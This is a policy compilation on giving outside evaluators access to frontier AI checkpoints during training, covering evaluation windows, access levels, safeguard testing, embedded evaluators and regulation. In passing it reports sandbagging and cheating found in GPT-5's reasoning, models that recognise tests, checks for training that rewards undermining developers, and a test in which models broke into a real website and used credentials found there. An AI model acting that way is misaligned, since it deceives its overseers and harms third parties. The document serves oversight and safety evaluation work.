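An AI model did much of the research for this compilation, and the compilation's author only spot-checked the results. METR's own report confirms the four-week figure for GPT-5, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) gives the same date, September 22, for UK AISI's access to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The SecureBio dates, April 2 to 9, come from OpenAI's system card, as quoted in the compilation.

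METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7, giving METR 20 business days, the minimum that the EU Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio's eight days included only six weekdays. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

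Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses. Evaluators can run existing tests, but they have little time to design new ones, build tools suited to the model or repeat a test that failed. Apollo, for example, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another two days later, before the launch on February 5. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

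Charnock's team acknowledges that over a longer window of 20 business days, the model may change so much that the evaluator's results no longer describe the version people use. One answer is to use the early checkpoint to prepare the tests. Suppose that building and debugging a set of tests takes 15 business days and running it takes three. An evaluator with an early checkpoint can build and debug the tests while training continues, and then needs only three days with the release candidate. Running the same tests on both versions also shows how much the model has changed. AISI has described a schedule that would suit this approach, with tests at intervals across a model's life, including when a model still in training first beats the best existing models on general benchmarks.

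Deeper access can partly make up for lack of time. If a checkpoint answers a short question correctly once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who sees only its answers may need thousands of tries to detect this, while one who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible token can do so with one query. This works only for short answers, so it doesn't help much with long tasks such as a cyberattack.

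### Repairing safeguards and software

Before a model's release, early access can also help people repair its safeguards or use it to find and repair flaws in other software. The two kinds of work need different access, and success in one is little evidence of success in the other.

For safeguards, the main public example is Anthropic and OpenAI's 2025 work with UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's part as voluntary. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies gave the institutes several versions of their classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests. They also shared details such as how the safeguards fit together, which weaknesses they already knew of and how the classifiers scored particular inputs. With this information, testers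 could look for weak points directly instead of guessing what had blocked them.

This kind of testing needs a version that already has its safeguards. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining has no refusals to overcome, so sharing it with outsiders would risk a leak without helping anyone fix the finished model. Testers do need several successive versions to check whether each fix worked and whether it created a new weakness.

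Measured results exist for safeguards as a whole, but it is harder to find results that show how much outsiders contributed. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell by almost a factor of five. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques, so it doesn't measure what early access achieved. To measure that, a developer could keep some attacks secret from its repair team and run them before and after fixing the faults that outsiders had found.

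Anthropic and OpenAI have set up programmes to give defenders a head start on software flaws, but these involved models that were finished or nearly so, rather than checkpoints from earlier in training. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations so that they could find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available. OpenAI at first restricted Astra's most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers, and planned wider access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

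The clearest published result for Astra came from OpenAI's own testing, in which the model found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI was disclosing them to the maintainers in September. A developer can therefore give software makers a head start on fixing flaws without giving them the model. It can run the checkpoint on its own secure machines, search important programs for flaws and send only the reports. This protects the weights but limits the search to programs the developer can examine, which would exclude a bank's private systems.

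A head start also has to be long enough for software makers to write a fix and for users to install it. UK AISI estimates that open models catch up with the hacking performance of closed ones in about four to seven months. Sharing an earlier checkpoint could lengthen the head start by some weeks, but the checkpoint would probably find fewer flaws than the finished model and might lack its safety training. The benefit also disappears if attackers gain access too. Members of a private forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

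### Whether outsiders can forecast the final model

No outside body appears to have published a forecast of a final model based on checkpoints that a developer shared during training. METR's GPT-5 report comes fairly close, since it assessed whether "incremental further development" of the model could pose risks. But METR was judging a model close to release and what might follow it, not predicting GPT-5's final scores from earlier versions. Apollo's joint studies with OpenAI compared checkpoints of o3 and described how the model had changed, but made no advance prediction that others could check.

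Sharing checkpoints to help outsiders forecast the finished model's capabilities is an experiment that a developer can run with little effort, because forecasters mostly need scores rather than weights. They also need to know what training remains, since a switch to maths-rich text or a large amount of RL can matter more than anything visible in the scores so far. An outsider who received ten checkpoints and no training plan might forecast less accurately than one who received a graph of the scores and a good description of the plan.

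A developer could first test outside forecasting on an old training run. It would give several groups the scores from the first half of the run and the original plan for the second, ask each to forecast the remaining scores with an interval, and then reveal the results. The tests should be unpublished, since the forecasters may already know how the released model performed on public ones. If outside forecasts were no better than the developer's own, there would be little reason to share checkpoints from a current run for forecasting, though other purposes might still justify sharing them.

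### Four ways to give access

A developer can share a checkpoint without handing over its weights. Arrangements range from the most restrictive, where the developer runs tests written by the evaluator, to the least restrictive, where the developer transfers the model. The table compares four forms of access.

| Form of access | What the evaluator can do | What the developer exposes | What the evaluator exposes |
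|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the evaluator's tests | Compare checkpoints on fixed tests | The model's answers | Its full set of tests |
| The evaluator sends remote queries | Change the questions in response to the answers | Answers, and often written reasoning | Its questions, if the developer records them |
| The evaluator works on the developer's machines | Also retrain the model and inspect data or internal activity, where permitted | Potentially most of what staff can see | Its tests and tools, unless the system hides them |
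| The developer transfers the weights | Run any experiment on the model | The model itself | Little or nothing |

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators have secrets to protect, as developers do, especially test questions they keep unpublished so that no model can learn them in advance. A developer that ran such a test on every checkpoint could train a later version on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Some arrangements address this. For example, Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, that outside evaluations use settings meant to prevent the storage of content.

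Developer-run tests are still a good place to start. They can cover dozens of checkpoints without giving anyone outside direct access. Apollo, which proposed them in its case for training-run assessments, thinks developers could try them right away. Apollo also discusses the danger of running outsiders' code on a training cluster, which a developer could reduce by having coding agents scan the code first. The evaluator would still have to trust that the developer tested the right checkpoints, but an auditor could confirm this later if the developer had filed the checkpoints' hashes in advance.

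An evaluator looking for hidden tendencies needs to follow up on strange answers, though, and fixed tests don't allow that. Remote queries do, but they expose more of the model's output. The written reasoning is the most sensitive part because a competitor with enough of it could train its own model on it. Apollo suggests keeping the work on machines the developer controls and limiting how much data can leave them.

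Developers rarely need to transfer the weights, because evaluators can study a model in depth through interfaces or on the developer's premises, as Charnock and colleagues note. A transfer might make sense if a government laboratory has to combine the model with classified material, but then the laboratory needs security at least as good as the developer's.

Where the tests run also affects public safety. OpenAI describes an outside security test in which the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment let them connect. The invented target had the same name as a real website, and a model attacked that site, apparently through a basic flaw, and used credentials it found there. OpenAI's own July incident shows that developers make serious mistakes too, so the safer choice is whichever environment has better isolation and monitoring, which may not be the developer's.

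### What deeper access exposes

Apollo divides training-run assessments into three levels according to what the evaluator examines, and each level exposes different secrets.

Checkpoint tests involve only the models, whether the developer or the evaluator runs them. The main thing at risk is the large volume of answers and reasoning the models produce.

**Data inspections** cover the example answers used in training, the RL tasks and graders, and records of what the model did on those tasks. To interpret the records, an evaluator needs to know a good deal about the training method, such as how the developer scores attempts and which ones it discards.

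**Process reviews** cover the developer's decisions. The developer logs each time it restarts from an earlier checkpoint, adds data or repairs a grader, and records the observation that prompted the change. Apollo expects this log, perhaps with some parts blacked out, to be considerably easier to share than the data.

For security, the most important distinction is between secrets that are valuable only in bulk and secrets short enough to remember. A few training examples are of little use to a competitor, and a limit on outgoing data can stop an evaluator from taking millions. But such a limit can't stop an evaluator from remembering a clever change to the training method. Confidentiality agreements are the usual protection for such secrets, and they depend on evaluators keeping their word.

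Developers can limit what they expose by first sharing a run that is already out of date, or only the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently. They can also search the data for the evaluator. The evaluator writes instructions for an AI grader, for example to look for reasoning about how to protect a goal from training, and the developer returns the scores and a few of the highest-scoring passages. The evaluator will probably need to see some raw data to get the instructions right.

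Charnock and colleagues offer a more general scheme, with three levels of access to a model and to information about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Added exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and raw reasoning, including from checkpoints and versions with fewer refusals | Topics in the training data, list of safeguards, basic claims about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Dangerous answers and the model's reasoning |
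| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities and control over how the model chooses tokens | Also detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 business days | Clues to the model's size and design |
| AL3 | Also full internal activity and custom training methods | Also detailed data composition and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Enough detail to help reconstruct parts of the model |

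The scheme is useful for stating what an evaluator received, which published reports often leave unclear. But it places checkpoints at the lowest level, alongside ordinary queries to a single model, even though a series of checkpoints can reveal more than those queries. Someone comparing neighbouring checkpoints may be able to infer what data the developer used between them, particularly if the interface also returns token probabilities. A developer who shares two checkpoints for a rehearsal therefore risks revealing much less than one who shares two hundred.

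In January 2026, Charnock's team judged that AL2 was clearly feasible for developers. They also found that no leading developer appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires, and that nobody had given outside evaluators AL3's full access to a closed model's internal activity. OpenAI's agreements from November cover more information, including some training data and records of the training process.

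### What to tell governments and the public

Sharing information without the checkpoints themselves can provide some of the benefits of early sharing. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies committed to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate, and to be open about how they did so unless this would cause disproportionate harm. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) sets out what companies could disclose before a large run begins. The table lists some of the proposals.

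| Information | How it would help | Why a company might object |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Evaluators and security agencies can have staff ready | Competitors could adjust their own releases |
| Expected computation | Shows whether the run will cross a legal threshold | Reveals costs and likely performance |
| Description of the training data | Biological sequence data, for instance, would point to particular dangers | Reveals valuable sources and may invite copyright claims |
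| Expected abilities and risk level | Others can prepare, and can later compare the forecast with the result | Reveals likely performance |
| Plan for monitoring the run | Shows how the company would notice a surprise | Could point attackers to weaknesses |

Belfield also wants companies to name the teams that will evaluate the model and say how many weeks those teams will have. After the release, anyone could check whether the company had kept its word. The other items can be checked against one another, since the length of a run, its computation and the amount of data should roughly fit the predicted ability. If they don't, a government would have reason to ask questions.

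The paper answers three objections. Preparing the information would cost little compared with the run, because companies already have nearly all of it. Where publication would increase risk, a company could publish a general statement and give the details only to trusted bodies such as its home government. Commercial secrecy has to be weighed against the public benefit item by item. Belfield doesn't say what each of those judgements should be, and most real disagreements would be about them. For example, the exact dates of a run would help an evaluator plan its work, but they would also help a rival plan a launch.

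A government can do much of the work of preparing hospitals or network operators for a more capable model without a checkpoint, if it knows when to expect the model and has a credible forecast of what it will be able to do. It needs access to the model only to check the forecast or to investigate a danger the company might have missed.

### Arguments about deep access

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the danger arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and outsiders can't examine those through an interface to the model. Another reason for embedding evaluators is that some models recognise tests, which Apollo Research also cites in arguing for white-box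 access (access to a model's internal workings).

METR's GPT-5 report also says that evaluations of this kind should ideally happen before or during training, though it assigns that work to developers. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, says that Apollo, METR and CAISI lack the time and access for rigorous tests. Apollo and METR would gain work and influence from deeper access, but the Hugging Face incident supports their point.

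Developers' most serious worry is about exposing secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computation and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic sees this as a reason to give evaluators deep access, so that they can report conclusions the company couldn't support in public itself. But good evaluators work for several companies. METR now has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a researcher who learns a training method at one may find it hard to ignore at the other. Charnock's team suggests borrowing practices from other industries, such as dividing duties so that no one person sees everything. Evaluators could also use separate teams for competing developers, though a small organisation might not have enough qualified people.

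Delay is a weaker objection to outside testing during training than just before release, because outsiders can test earlier checkpoints while the run continues, whereas assessing the final model holds up the launch. But if they find something serious enough, the developer should stop training, and avoiding that delay would defeat the purpose of testing. Outside testing also takes researchers' time, since they have to answer questions and set up secure systems. A single contact person and standard terms would reduce that burden.

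The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can complement internal ones but can't replace them, because a company's own staff know its systems best. Few of the people asking for access would disagree. The dispute is over whether anyone should have to take the company's word for its results. Apollo is sceptical of the common argument that giving outsiders access will save developers money because they will find faults during training. Developers already look hard for faults that make a model less useful, and outsiders are most needed to find faults that don't reduce its usefulness.

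### Embedded evaluators: promises and delivery

In September 2026, the debate shifted from short tests to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them. The commitment, which Gyges (2026) quotes in full in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, covers "training pipelines and processes" as well as completed models and cites the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that OpenAI had confirmed the plan but had not named a partner or set terms.

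AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, set a standard for these promises. Under this standard, evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, and no payment should depend on what they find. Companies should host several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should control their own reports, with redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, and be protected from retaliation. They should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees who do similar work. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

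By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun.

| Host | Evaluator | Arrangement | Access that bears on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff, from October | Employee-like access to internal systems |
| OpenAI | Apollo | Six staff for four months | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of the developer's interventions |
| OpenAI | METR | A first phase on one run | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from the largest RL run |
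| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Transcripts from past training and tests, and selected alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Researchers who study models' internal activity | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |

The OpenAI terms come mostly from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). They are an advance for anyone who wants outsiders to examine a training run. METR can set its own priorities within the RL run and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. Apollo will assess, among other things, whether training rewarded the model for undermining its developers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists this among four claims that a developer must be able to support, and a test of the final model can't settle it.

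The access still falls well short of an employee's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says so, and adds that OpenAI decides on each request for more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

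Limits on publication may matter more than missing messages. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which no release test would cover. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo can report something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused. Transluce will also give its complete findings, including those it can't publish, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has power over the company.

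Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the original promise. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed within weeks, states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have little means of checking those conclusions. The report was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so it doesn't yet show what embedded evaluators can learn from checkpoints.

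Gyges argues that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. METR discloses the social ties and says it shares a research centre with some staff of AI laboratories. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its findings, since an evaluator with no power to stop a training run can still discover something the company would find hard to ignore. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts part of the criticism, warning that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) likewise treats access as only the beginning. A developer could answer these doubts by stating before a run which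 outside findings would make it pause.

### What the law requires

No rule in the EU, California, New York or Illinois appears to require a developer to give outsiders a checkpoint during training. The EU Code of Practice comes closest, but signing it is voluntary, as CIO Dive notes. Signatories are expected to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues infer that, during a full risk assessment, this probably includes checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and raw reasoning, though they acknowledge that the text is open to interpretation. Signatories are also expected to run lighter tests during development, but they can do these internally.

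California's SB 53 deals mainly with published safety frameworks and reports to the state. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one developer interprets its Californian and European duties. Its risk process covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally deployed models that might get around oversight. Under this interpretation, an undeployed checkpoint would usually fall outside the process.

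New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also centres on published frameworks and incident reports, according to a November 2026 summary by The Paypers, a trade publication. A new Illinois law goes further and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026. An annual audit could take place long after a training run has ended, so how much auditors can learn about the training process may depend on which checkpoints and records the developer has kept.
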